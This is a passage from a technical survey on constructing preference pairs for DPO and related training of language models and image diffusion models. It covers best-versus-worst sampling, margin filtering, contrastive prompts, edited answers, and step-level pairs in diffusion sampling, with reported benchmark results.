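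Judge bias is more of a problem. If the judge overrates some feature, pairing the best-scoring sample with the worst selects for that feature as well as quality. This happened with length when Chen and colleagues left out their length penalty. The table also assumes that scores follow a bell curve even at the extremes, where real scores are least likely to do so.

### Finding the Sweet Spot

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested what happens to best-versus-worst selection as the number of samples grows. They started with supervised fine-tuned and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, four models in all. Each model answered prompts from a public dataset at temperature 0.8, and a reward model scored the answers. The researchers then used DPO to train each starting model on one pair per prompt.

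Sampling a few more answers per prompt helped a great deal. Llama-3-8B-Instruct began with a length-controlled win rate of 23.8% on AlpacaEval 2. Training raised it to 31.9% with two answers per prompt, 45.2% with five and 46.9% with 20, but only to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. The other three models didn't improve steadily with more answers either.

To find out which answers made the best pairs, Xiao and colleagues drew 200 answers to each prompt and picked seven: the ones with the highest and lowest scores, and the ones with scores closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. Seven answers can form 21 pairs, so the team built 21 datasets for each of the four models and trained 84 policies.

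In most cases, the best pairs combined a chosen answer two standard deviations above the mean with a rejected answer two standard deviations below it. These pairs gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a win rate of 48.18%. The win rate was 34.63% when the chosen answers were the same but the rejected answers were one standard deviation above the mean. No pairing made a policy worse than it was before training.

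A repeat with 400 answers per prompt shows more clearly where the trouble lies. The table gives the win rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Rejected answer | Chosen answer has the highest score | Chosen answer is 2 standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| 2 standard deviations below the mean | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| 1 below | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| At the mean | 48.2% | 46.8% |
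| 1 above | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| 2 above | 28.4% | not tested |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that rejecting an answer two standard deviations below the mean is crucial. But when the chosen answer had the highest score, rejecting an average answer worked almost as well. This fits earlier experiments, cited in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, in which pairing the best answer with a random one did about as well as pairing it with the worst. The clearest lessons from the table are to avoid pairing answers with close scores and to avoid using the lowest-scoring answer as the rejected one.

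It is less clear why the lowest score does so much harm. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the widest margins saturate the loss, leaving little to learn, and that the policy overfits to outliers. Best-versus-worst pairs did produce the lowest training loss of the six datasets whose loss they tracked. But their saturation argument treats the reward model's scores as part of the loss, whereas DPO's loss contains only the policy's log-ratios. Saturation and random scoring errors should also affect both extremes equally, yet choosing the highest-scoring sample did little or no harm.

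One possibility is that the lowest-scoring answer out of hundreds is often broken, for example because an improbable token derailed it. The policy would then learn to avoid a failure it rarely produces. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) suggests why this could matter so much. Because the loss uses logarithms, cutting a probability from 2% to 1% counts as much as doubling one from 40% to 80%, so the rejected answer can dominate training.

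The resulting recipe is simple:

1. Sample five answers and reject the one with the lowest score.
2. Sample more answers, up to a total of $n$.
3. Choose the answer with the highest score among all $n$.

The lowest of five scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, not two, but the table suggests that anything between these values works well. All four models improved as $n$ rose from 5 to 200, although Llama-3-8B-Instruct slipped slightly between 100 and 200. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave similar results with a second reward model, and its scores on four academic benchmarks didn't fall below their starting level.

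The experiment with 400 answers reached a win rate of 49.1%, compared with 45.2% for ordinary best-versus-worst selection from five. That is a modest gain of about four points for 80 times as many answers. Another team's DPO run had already reached 48.2% from the same starting model with five answers per prompt. For most purposes, five to 20 answers seem to be enough.

### Discarding close pairs

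Developers can also widen the average margin by discarding pairs with narrow margins. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) tested this on an image generator, with four images per prompt. Training on the pair with the widest margin worked best, training on the pair with the narrowest worked worst, and training on all six possible pairs fell in between. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) proves that DPO can converge faster on pairs with a wide reward margin if the policy's own probabilities differ widely in the same direction. But the policy already ranks such pairs correctly, so faster convergence doesn't necessarily mean that it learns more.

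A strict filter leaves little data. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), which mixes the policy's answers with those of a stronger teacher, raising the required margin from one point to five cut the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815. The stricter filter selected pairs with much worse rejected answers, whose average rating fell from 3.70 to 0.92, while the average for chosen answers stayed at about 6.

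Diwan, Ergen and colleagues (2025), in *Clear Preferences Leave Traces*, filter pairs using the reference model's log-probabilities instead of a judge's scores. They compute each answer's average log-probability per token and keep a pair if the two averages differ by more than a threshold, regardless of which is higher. In their public dataset, pairs with larger differences in probability also had larger differences in GPT-4's quality scores.

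No single filter threshold suited every model. One Llama model scored 7.80 out of 10 on MT-Bench when trained on the 31% of pairs that passed the filter, compared with 7.40 when trained on all of them. Mistral-7B did best with 70% of the pairs, and stricter thresholds removed almost all of its gain.

This result appears to conflict with *DCRM*, where a large difference in log-probability counts against a pair. The conflict may arise because Diwan and colleagues used a dataset of answers from many models, where a large difference in probability may separate strong answers from weak ones. Two samples from one policy would rarely differ by as much as 1 in log-probability per token, so a threshold of 1 would probably discard nearly all self-generated pairs.

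Filtering after judging also doesn't reduce the amount of judging. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares random selection with more elaborate ways of choosing which of the policy's answers to pair during online DPO, with a fixed budget for labels and training. The elaborate methods showed little advantage over random selection.

### Opposed prompts

Developers can prompt a model for clearly contrasting replies instead of relying on chance to produce them. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) argue that two samples from one prompt are often too alike to label reliably. In one example, a user wanted to damage someone's reputation, and both sampled replies helped. The AI judge still gave one of them a 58% chance of being better, a more confident verdict than it gave on most pairs.

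Their method, RLCD, works as follows:

1. Write two nearly identical versions of each prompt, one asking for a harmless reply, for example, and the other for a harmful reply.
2. Sample one answer to each version.
3. Mark the answer to the positive version as chosen, without asking a judge.
4. Train a reward model on the pairs, then train the policy with reinforcement learning.

The two versions differ by only a few words, so that the answers differ as little as possible in other ways.

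Yang and colleagues compared RLCD with the usual method, in which a language model labels two random samples from the same prompt. The policy was always LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model from Meta, but either LLaMA-7B or the larger LLaMA-30B produced the training pairs. People compared 200 pairs of outputs for each task on an eight-point scale. The two methods' scores add up to 9, so 4.5 each is a tie.

| Quality compared | Pairs from 7B model: RLCD | Pairs from 7B model: random pairs | Pairs from 30B model: RLCD | Pairs from 30B model: random pairs |
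|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 5.62 | 3.38 | 4.71 | 4.29 |
| Helpfulness on the same prompts | 4.64 | 4.36 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| Helpfulness on requests for help | 5.88 | 3.12 | 4.51 | 4.49 |
| Quality of story outlines | 5.97 | 3.03 | 4.76 | 4.24 |

RLCD had a large advantage on three of the four measures with the 7B model. With the 30B model, the advantage almost vanished, and the two methods were effectively tied on both measures of helpfulness. GPT-4 preferred the story outlines from the policy trained on random pairs, by 64% to 36%.

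Another experiment suggests that the weak judge was the main problem. Yang and colleagues kept the answers from opposed prompts but had the language model relabel them. With the 7B model, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on the original labels in 76% to 89% of comparisons across tasks. With the 30B model, the range was 36% to 55%. The small model could produce a harmless and a harmful reply on request, but it couldn't reliably label them afterwards.

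Some of the 7B model's labeling errors were also systematic. A reward model trained on its labels for random pairs matched human judgments of harmlessness on only 35.6% of test pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing. The reward model trained on RLCD's pairs was only slightly better than guessing, at 52.4%. Judges have improved a lot since 2023, so the case for avoiding random pairs is weaker now than it was for LLaMA-7B.

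Opposed prompts can also produce wrong labels, because sampling is still random and a model may ignore the instruction. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, therefore check each pair with the score

$$R = \log\frac{\pi(a_1\mid p_+,q)}{\pi(a_1\mid p_-,q)} - \log\frac{\pi(a_2\mid p_+,q)}{\pi(a_2\mid p_-,q)},$$

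where $q$ is the user's question, $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the positive and negative instructions, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the answers they produced. The score is high if the positive instruction raises the probability of $a_1$ more than that of $a_2$. It resembles DPO's implicit reward, but compares one model under two instructions instead of two models. Training then uses the score to set how far apart the policy should push the two answers.

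On a safety dataset, with Llama 2 7B as the policy and GPT-4 as the evaluator, the full method won 53% of comparisons and lost 24% against a version that sampled both answers from the same prompt. Against a version without the extra score, it won 30% and lost 17%. In this experiment, sampling the answers from different prompts seems to have mattered more than using the extra score to check the labels.

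### Editing one answer into the other

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tries to remove the irrelevant differences that often accompany a wide gap in quality. The policy writes an answer, and a stronger model makes small edits to improve it. The edited version becomes the chosen answer and the original becomes the rejected one.

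For the question about basil, an editor might take the second answer and add the advice to remove the flowers. The original and edited answers would differ only in that useful advice, so a judge wouldn't have to weigh it against the exact instruction about the soil.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built four datasets from the same 32,000 prompts, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the policy and GPT-4 Turbo as both editor and judge. They tried several losses, including APO-zero, which explicitly raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected answer's, while DPO controls only the difference between the two. The table gives the largest change in percentage points on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers.

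| Source of the pairs | DPO | APO-zero |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's answer and an edited version | +0.55 | +7.65 |
| Two of the policy's own samples, with a judge | +4.00 | +4.65 |
| Answers from other models, with a judge | +1.10 | +0.80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's own answer preferred to the policy's | −5.00 | −1.70 |

Edited pairs gave the best result, but only with the new loss, APO-zero. With ordinary DPO, pairs of random samples did much better than edited pairs. These figures overstate every method's improvement, because each comes from the best of 18 saved versions of the policy, chosen by their scores on that same benchmark. The average improvement across all 18 versions for edited pairs with APO-zero was 2.93 points. On a second set of questions, the best result was 5.95 points for edited pairs and 5.35 for random samples. On AlpacaEval 2, random samples did better.

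The last row is the strongest evidence for editing. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen answers in both the first and last rows, but its unedited answers made the policy worse. Those answers differed from the policy's in many ways besides quality, and the policy could lower its loss by learning any of those differences.

Edited pairs weren't much more alike than random ones. On average, the two answers shared 43% of their distinct tokens after editing, compared with 39% for two samples from the policy and 24% when GPT-4 Turbo wrote its own answer. Random sampling already keeps style and wording similar, so editing mainly ensures that more of the remaining differences are improvements.

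### When every answer is good

Strong models can make it harder to find answers that differ enough in quality to pair. The Allen Institute for AI encountered this problem while building its open Olmo 3 models (*Olmo 3*, 2025). For the previous generation, the developers had several models answer each prompt and GPT-4o judge the answers. They then switched to newer models and a better judge, GPT-4.1, but the new data was no better than the old. They suspected that nearly all of the newer models' answers were good, which left too little difference between chosen and rejected answers.

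They responded by making the rejected answers worse. The table shows the average score on nine benchmarks for a development version of the 7-billion-parameter chat model.

| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
| Previous generation's data | 55.5 |
| Newer models and better judge | 55.4 |
| Also including weak models' answers for every prompt | 56.3 |
| Also rejecting the worst answer | 57.4 |
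| Qwen3 32B always preferred to Qwen3 0.6B, no judge | 57.6 |
| Judged pairs and Qwen3 pairs combined | 60.4 |

The judge-free Qwen3 pairs follow the delta learning approach of Geng and colleagues. The final chat model used both kinds of pairs, so Lambert's description of Olmo 3's preference data as a large model against a tiny one fits only part of the data. Combining them gave the best average score, but about two thirds of the lead over the Qwen3 pairs alone came from one reasoning benchmark.

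The reasoning version of Olmo 3 used only the Qwen3 pairs. Training it further to imitate the larger Qwen3 model's answers made it worse, but those answers became useful when the developers paired them with the tiny model's.

Rejecting the worst answer helped in Olmo 3 but did harm in Xiao and colleagues' experiment. The two rules differ, because Olmo 3 rejected the worst answer from a set by several models, while Xiao and colleagues rejected the lowest-scoring of hundreds from one model.

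None of these pairs came from Olmo 3's own random variation, so the results don't show that a strong policy's samples are useless, but they do suggest a problem for self-generated pairs. As a policy improves, its answers to easy prompts may all become good, and drawing more of them may then mostly produce apparent differences caused by the judge's errors. Harder prompts might restore real differences in quality without a weaker model.

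### What engineered contrasts teach by accident

A policy can learn the habits of whichever source always supplies the chosen answers, as with the emojis in Gemma's answers. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a formula for this risk. Suppose a share $p_c$ of the answers from the chosen source have some irrelevant feature, such as bullet points, and a share $p_r$ of those from the rejected source do. Someone who saw only that feature could guess the label correctly with probability

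$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r\rvert.$$

If the large model uses bullet points in 70% of its answers and the small one in 30%, bullet points alone predict 70% of the labels. Two samples from the same policy have no such systematic difference before they are judged.

Curci and colleagues trained OLMo2-1B on judged answers from many models, which raised its average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points. When they instead used answers from one large model and one small one, the average changed by −0.14 points across several such combinations. This conflicts with the findings of Geng and colleagues, whose labels based on model size worked about as well as a judge's on most tests.

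Length was the most obvious shortcut. Qwen3 4B wrote a longer answer than Qwen3 0.6B in 82% of pairs, while the chosen answer was longer in only 55% of the judged pairs. Answers from two OLMo models barely differed in length, but formatting still distinguished them on mathematics problems. A simple classifier using only features such as bold text ranked a random chosen answer above a random rejected one 83% of the time for these models, and 100% of the time for another pair.

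When the answers came from only two models, policies learned to separate chosen from rejected answers much more successfully during training but improved less on benchmarks. Curci and colleagues didn't remove the stylistic differences to test whether they caused the poor results. When they used answers from nine models, still without a judge, the average gain rose for three of the four policies, but it remained well below the gain from judged data.

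Olmo 3 found the same bias towards length. In a fifth of its unfiltered Qwen3 pairs, the chosen answer was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one, and the figure for judged pairs was almost as high. Olmo 3 limited the difference to 100 tokens in ordinary chat and multi-turn conversations. This lowered scores on some mathematics benchmarks at first, but the 7-billion-parameter model ended up stronger after reinforcement learning. A length limit doesn't remove other differences in style, though.

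Even a relevant contrast may not be the one developers intended. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on pairs with every combination of correct and incorrect answers. On science and technical tasks outside the training domain, the model scored 57.26% when the chosen answers were correct and the rejected ones incorrect, and 56.63% when these were reversed. The researchers infer that much of the benefit comes from the quality of the reasoning, not the final answer, although differences in style could also contribute.

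Engineered pairs can also miss the mistakes the policy makes. A negative prompt might produce the advice to water basil whenever you remember, which is easy to reject, but a good policy would seldom write it. A tiny model's errors may be equally irrelevant. Editing the policy's own answer avoids this problem, but only if the editor can find the mistake. Best-versus-worst selection uses mistakes the policy sometimes makes. But if all the policy's answers recommended too much water, no way of pairing them would correct the advice.

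## How are such pairs used for image generation and guidance?

Developers have unusual control over how much two samples from an image generator differ. Most image generators build a picture gradually from random noise, and fresh randomness can enter at every stage. Developers can therefore make two images that differ only in their final details, or two that have only the prompt in common.

### From noise to an image

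A diffusion model learns from damaged pictures. A program adds random noise to real images, and a neural network learns to predict that noise from the damaged image and its caption. To make a new image, a program called a sampler starts with pure noise. At each step, the network predicts the noise in the current image, and the sampler removes part of it and often adds a smaller amount of fresh noise. After 20 steps or so, a clean picture remains. One step looks like this:

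$$x_{t-1} = \mu_\theta(x_t, c) + \sigma_t\,\epsilon.$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy image at timestep $t$, which counts down to zero, and $c$ is the prompt. The network's prediction determines $\mu_\theta$, the next image before noise is added. The fresh noise $\epsilon$ is drawn from a bell curve, and $\sigma_t$ sets its size. The rest of the calculation is deterministic, so two images for the same prompt differ only because of their starting noise and the noise added during sampling.

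Suppose the prompt is "a basil plant in a blue pot on a kitchen windowsill". Different starting noise might move the pot from the left of the picture to the right. If two images share every step except the last few, the pot will be in the same place in both, but one may have crisper leaves.

### Judging finished images

The simplest way to train on such pairs is to copy the method for text: generate two images, have a judge choose the better one, and apply DPO. But DPO needs the probability of each output, and *Linear-DPO* (2026) explains that this is hard to compute for a diffusion model. The same image could have come from countless sequences of noisy images, and the calculation would have to include them all.

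Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids this calculation by giving every step that leads to the winning image the same label as the image. Training adds noise to both finished images. The loss falls as the policy becomes better than the reference model at predicting the noise in the winner and worse at predicting the noise in the loser. D3PO, also from 2023, labels steps the same way but uses images that the policy generates during training.

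A preference label for a whole image may not suit every denoising step. *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization* (Liang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) opens with the example of two images for the prompt "A cat jumps on a dog". The preferred image has the better layout, but the cat's leg has fused with the dog's body. The rejected image has cleaner details. If the whole-image label is also used to train the late steps, which fill in details, the model learns to favour the worse details.

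### Step-by-step preference optimization

Liang and colleagues' method, SPO, labels single steps:

1. Start from random noise and sample normally until timestep 750 out of 1,000. Before that point, the images are too noisy to compare.
2. From the current noisy image, draw four candidates for the next one. They differ only in their fresh noise.
3. Have a judge score the candidates. Mark the best as chosen and the worst as rejected.
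4. Pick one of the four at random, whatever its score, and continue from there.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the image is finished, and train the policy with the DPO loss on the pairs.

A single step has a probability that a computer can work out, because the candidates follow a bell curve around the planned next image. The shared starting point also simplifies the loss. If $x_w$ and $x_l$ are the chosen and rejected candidates, the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss becomes

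$$h_w - h_l = \frac{(x_w - x_l)\cdot(\mu_\theta - \mu_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma_t^2},$$

where $\mu_\theta$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ are the next images planned by the policy and the reference model. Training therefore moves the policy's planned image in the direction that leads from the loser to the winner. Most of that direction is irrelevant, since the candidates' random noise differs in every one of the thousands of numbers that represent the image. As with text, these irrelevant parts cancel out only over many pairs.

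The judge has to score noisy images, which ordinary reward models are not trained on. Liang and colleagues started with PickScore, a reward model trained on people's choices between generated images. They fine-tuned it on Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of more than 580,000 such choices, after adding equal noise to both images in each pair and assuming that people's preferences would stay the same. The judge also receives the timestep and works from an estimate of the clean image. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD 1.5), an older and smaller model than SDXL, SPO raised the aesthetic score from 5.365 to 5.887 with the new judge, but only to 5.410 with unmodified PickScore.

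Carrying a random candidate forward was even more important. The aesthetic score was 3.963 when the team always continued from the winner and 5.338 when they always continued from the loser, both below the untrained model's score. The team attributes this to a lack of variety, because the policy then trains only on unusually good or unusually bad intermediate images.

The main results are for SDXL, a larger open model. The aesthetic score comes from a program trained on people's 1-to-10 ratings of real images. GenEval measures how often images match the objects, colours, numbers and positions in the prompt.

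| Version of SDXL | Aesthetic score | PickScore | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.950 | 21.95 | 53.43% |
| Diffusion-DPO | 6.015 | 22.64 | 59.58% |
| SPO | 6.364 | 23.06 | 55.20% |

SPO made SDXL's images considerably more attractive by this measure, but Diffusion-DPO did more to make them match the prompt. This is consistent with SPO's design, because candidates from one noisy image share a layout and so provide little information about where to put things.

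The PickScore result is weak evidence, because the judge started out as a copy of PickScore. The aesthetic score is more independent, although it and PickScore both build on CLIP, a network that matches images with text. People also preferred SPO, but less decisively. Ten people compared 300 pairs of images from SPO and another version of SDXL, and SPO won 52.8% of the comparisons on general preference and 58.3% on visual appeal.

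Diffusion-DPO also learned from a fixed set of human-labelled images, so its lower aesthetic score might reflect old data rather than coarse labels. D3PO is a fairer comparison because it trained on the policy's own images, with PickScore as the judge. It scored 5.527 on SD 1.5, compared with SPO's 5.887. Labelling single steps seems to improve aesthetics, although SPO's better judge may explain part of the difference. Training SDXL and the judge with SPO took about 5% of the computing time that Diffusion-DPO needed.

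### When one step is too small

Liang and colleagues noticed that a single step in SDXL changed the image so little that the best and worst candidates from the same noisy image were hard to tell apart. The DPO loss initially gives such pairs as much weight as clear ones, so their labels need to be reliable.

The solution was to let the candidates become more different before judging them. The sampler draws four candidates as before and runs each one through several more steps with its own fresh noise. The judge then picks a winner and a loser. With enough steps, this would turn back into a comparison of finished images.

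Comparing candidates after four steps instead of one had a small measured benefit. SDXL's aesthetic score was 6.359 with one step, 6.268 with two, 6.364 with four and 6.423 with five, which shows no steady trend. The other measures improved slightly between one step and four, then mostly fell. One-step differences on SDXL were evidently clear enough to provide most of the gain, even though they may be hard to judge.

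Another solution is to discard pairs that the judge scores almost equally. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) does this in a method called latent preference optimization (LPO). LPO also draws four candidates from one noisy image and pairs the best with the worst. It converts their two scores into probabilities that add up to one, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and keeps the pair only if the probabilities differ by more than a threshold.

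The threshold changes during sampling because the amount of fresh noise does. Candidates differ more at noisy steps, so a fixed threshold would discard too many pairs from the later, cleaner steps. LPO uses

$$\text{threshold}_t = m + (M-m)\,\frac{\sigma_t - \sigma_{\min}}{\sigma_{\max}-\sigma_{\min}},$$

where $m$ and $M$ are the lowest and highest thresholds and $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest amounts of fresh noise. On SDXL, the threshold ranges from 0.45 to 0.6. The judge must therefore give the winner at least a 72.5% chance of being better at the cleanest steps, and at least 80% at the noisiest.

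In tests on SD 1.5, the changing threshold produced an aesthetic score of 5.945. Four fixed thresholds between 0.3 and 0.6 produced scores from 5.832 to 5.900, so the filter's exact setting doesn't seem to matter much.

LPO's judge, which matters more, is a diffusion model with a scoring layer, so it can score noisy images directly in the compressed form the sampler uses. SPO's judge has to estimate the clean image first and decode it into pixels, and at high noise the estimate is blurry. LPO could therefore train on almost the whole denoising process, including the noisy early steps that SPO skips.

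Those early steps were the most useful. Training only on timesteps 750 to 950 gave SD 1.5 a GenEval score of 48.28%, nearly the same as training on all of them (48.39%) and well above the original model's 42.56%. Training only on the last steps, from 200 to 0, lowered the score to 40.11%. When Liang and colleagues extended SPO to the earliest steps, its results became worse than the untrained model's, probably because their judge couldn't score such noisy images accurately. With a judge that can score them, training on single-step pairs can improve layout as well as detail. On SDXL, LPO and SPO had almost equal aesthetic scores (6.360 and 6.343), but LPO scored 59.27% on GenEval and SPO only 50.52%.

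The LPO paper also questions the assumption that adding equal noise to two images preserves people's preference between them. In Pick-a-Pic, more than 70% of the winning images scored below the loser on either aesthetics or a measure of how well they matched the prompt. If the winner is better only in fine detail, heavy noise hides that advantage and makes the label wrong. LPO therefore trains its judge only on the roughly one-third of pairs in which the winner matches the prompt at least as well as the loser and isn't much less attractive.

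### Pairs with no usable difference

Finished images can also be too alike in the respects that matter. *OSPO* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined 16,000 self-generated pairs, chosen by best-versus-worst selection, from Janus-Pro-7B, a model that can both produce and interpret images. Unlike a diffusion model, it generates an image as a series of tokens, much as a language model generates text.

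Oh and colleagues checked whether the winner was really better by splitting each prompt into yes-or-no questions. For the basil prompt, these might be whether there is a basil plant, whether the pot is blue, and whether it stands on a windowsill. They call a pair "preference-ambiguous" if both images get the same answer to every question. They call the worst of these pairs "preference-false", because both images get everything right or both get everything wrong, yet the method still picks a winner.

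Ambiguous pairs were common in every category of prompt, from simple colours to complex scenes. They can't teach a model to follow the prompt more closely, which was the purpose of the training, though they could still be useful if one image is sharper or better composed. The count contains some errors, because the model answered the questions about its own images, and its answers matched those of a stronger model only 87% of the time.

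Oh and colleagues' remedy resembles Yang and colleagues' use of opposed prompts for text. Janus-Pro alters the original prompt by replacing, swapping or dropping something, for example changing "a blue house and a purple cat" to "a purple house and a blue cat". It then adds the same background description to both versions and generates an image from each. The image from the original prompt is the winner. The program keeps the pair only if the winner does well on the questions and the loser fails at least one.

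After this training, Janus-Pro-7B's score for rendering colours correctly rose from 0.52 to 0.86, compared with 0.74 after training on best-against-worst pairs. Its GenEval score rose from 0.80 to 0.83, while best-against-worst pairs did not improve it. The new method also changed the loss, so the lead may not be due entirely to the pairs. Filtering and selecting the pairs contributed part of the lead, raising an average score for colours, shapes and textures from 0.716 to 0.756.

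Both images in a preference pair may be bad, even when one is clearly better. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, point out that the preferred images in Pick-a-Pic often have visible flaws, and a label that one image is better doesn't show what a good image would look like. They instead use professional photographs as winners and make each loser by having an older image model repaint the most prominent part of the photograph, usually badly. Trained on only 512 such pairs, SD 1.5 and the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium did about as well on automatic measures as with ordinary preference data. However, the models first went through a separate stage of training towards real photographs, which may have produced much of the gain.

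### Models that sample without fresh noise

Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux, two image generators from 2024, are flow-matching models, a newer family. The network in such a model predicts a velocity, the direction and speed at which the current image should change to become a clean one. The most common version, rectified flow, trains the network on straight lines between noise and real images. The sampler follows the predicted velocity and normally adds no fresh noise, so the starting noise completely determines the image.

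SPO can't work this way, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge. Four candidates from the same noisy image would be identical. SPO's loss would also be undefined, because it divides by $\sigma_t^2$, which would be zero.

*Flow-GRPO* (2025) puts the randomness back. It uses GRPO, which compares a whole group of samples instead of a pair, but GRPO also needs steps with a random element. The solution is to replace some of the old noise at each step with new noise. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) writes the modified step as

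$$x_{\text{random}} = x_{\text{fixed}} - \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\,\hat\epsilon + \sigma_t\,\epsilon,$$

where $x_{\text{fixed}}$ is the result of the ordinary step, $\hat\epsilon$ is the network's estimate of the starting noise, $\epsilon$ is fresh noise, and $t$ now runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (a clean image).

Suppose the image is halfway, at $t = 0.5$, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and $\sigma_t = 0.1$. Ignoring the small change from the ordinary step, the formula reduces the old noise's standard deviation by 0.01, to 0.49, and adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The variances of independent noises add, so the total standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.49^2 + 0.1^2}$, or almost exactly 0.5. The network therefore receives images with the amount of noise it was trained to handle. *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects*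 (2026) notes that, in theory, the random sampler produces the same distribution of images at each noise level as the fixed one.

*Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) gets a similar effect by removing more noise than the schedule requires, then adding fresh noise to return to the planned level. For example, if the planned noise level is 0.5, the sampler might go down to 0.4 and add fresh noise of 0.3, since $0.4^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.5^2$.

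Both approaches restore the small random differences between candidates that SPO depends on. In principle, a developer could now use a flow-matching model to draw several candidates from one noisy image and pair the best with the worst.

*Neighbor GRPO* uses a deterministic sampler and varies the starting noise. It makes slightly altered copies of one starting noise and generates an image from each, producing a set of similar images. Because a deterministic sampler gives no useful probabilities for its steps, the method substitutes probabilities based on the distances between the candidates. This preserves the speed of deterministic sampling, which usually needs fewer steps.

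Two different starting noises are enough to produce a pair of finished images, even without random steps. *Linear-DPO* derives a single version of the DPO loss for diffusion and flow-matching models by treating each step of either as a bell curve around a predicted image. *Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs* (2026) records the starting noise of each image in a pair. In a rectified flow, the starting noise and the finished image are the ends of a nearly straight path, so the image's earlier stages can be approximated from the two. Diffusion-DPO has to imitate those stages by adding unrelated noise to the finished image.

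### Guidance away from a second prediction

Preference pairs can also improve the sampler's second prediction, the one it steers away from. Most image generators use a technique called classifier-free guidance, in which the network makes two predictions at every step. One uses the prompt $c$. The other uses $c'$, which is either empty or a "negative prompt" listing things to avoid. The sampler combines them as

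$$\epsilon_{\text{guided}} = (1+\omega)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - \omega\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c'),$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction of the noise and $\omega$ is the guidance weight. If the two predictions for one number in the image are 0.5 and 0.3 and $\omega$ is 4, the result is 1.3. The sampler starts from the prediction with the prompt and goes four times the difference further, away from the other one.

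At each noise level, guidance favours images in proportion to

$$P(x_t \mid c)\left(\frac{P(x_t\mid c)}{P(x_t\mid c')}\right)^{\omega}.$$

This resembles the policy that DPO aims for, which multiplies the reference model's probability by a power of the ratio between the winners' and losers' probabilities. If the second prediction came from a model of the losers, guidance would push images away from what people dislike without further changes to the main model.

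Wang, Shui and colleagues (2025) build such a model in *Diffusion-NPO*. They swap the labels in ordinary preference pairs and train a copy of the generator to prefer the worse image. For Diffusion-DPO, the pairs are human-labelled and come from Pick-a-Pic. The same swap works for SPO's self-generated pairs, and methods that use a reward model can reverse its score instead. The sampler then uses the normal model for the first prediction and the reversed model for the second.

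The two models mustn't drift too far apart. If their predictions were completely independent, each with a variance of 1, the combined prediction would have a variance of $(1+\omega)^2 + \omega^2$, which is 41 when $\omega$ is 4. The image would be ruined. Wang and colleagues therefore mix some of the normal preference training back into the second model. If $\theta$ stands for the original weights, $\eta$ for the change from normal preference training and $\delta$ for the change from reversed training, the second model's weights are

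$$\theta_{\text{second}} = \theta + a\,\eta + b\,\delta,$$

with $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 1.

The reversed model improved every version of SDXL tested. With SPO, the aesthetic score rose from 6.348 to 6.438. Training longer on the original pairs was less effective. On SD 1.5, training Diffusion-DPO and the reversed model for 2,000 steps each gave an aesthetic score of 5.767, while training Diffusion-DPO alone for 20,000 steps gave 5.626.

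*Self-NPO* (2025) produces the second model without pairs or a judge, by training a copy of the generator on the generator's own images. These tend to have blurrier details and more distorted shapes than real photographs, so the copy becomes slightly worse than the original while remaining similar to it. To save time, the sampler stops partway and the network estimates the finished image in one step. The copy learns to predict that estimate from a noisier version of the same partial image.

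The table compares both methods on SDXL. Its scores can't be compared with those in the earlier table, which come from a different set of prompts. ImageReward is another reward model trained on human preferences.

| Main model | Second prediction | Aesthetic score | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | Same model | 6.114 | 22.06 | 0.625 |
| SDXL | Diffusion-NPO | 6.136 | 22.25 | 0.683 |
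| SDXL | Self-NPO | 6.226 | 22.26 | 0.670 |
| SDXL with Diffusion-DPO | Same model | 6.099 | 22.57 | 0.862 |
| SDXL with Diffusion-DPO | Diffusion-NPO | 6.112 | 22.69 | 0.921 |
| SDXL with Diffusion-DPO | Self-NPO | 6.179 | 22.67 | 0.878 |

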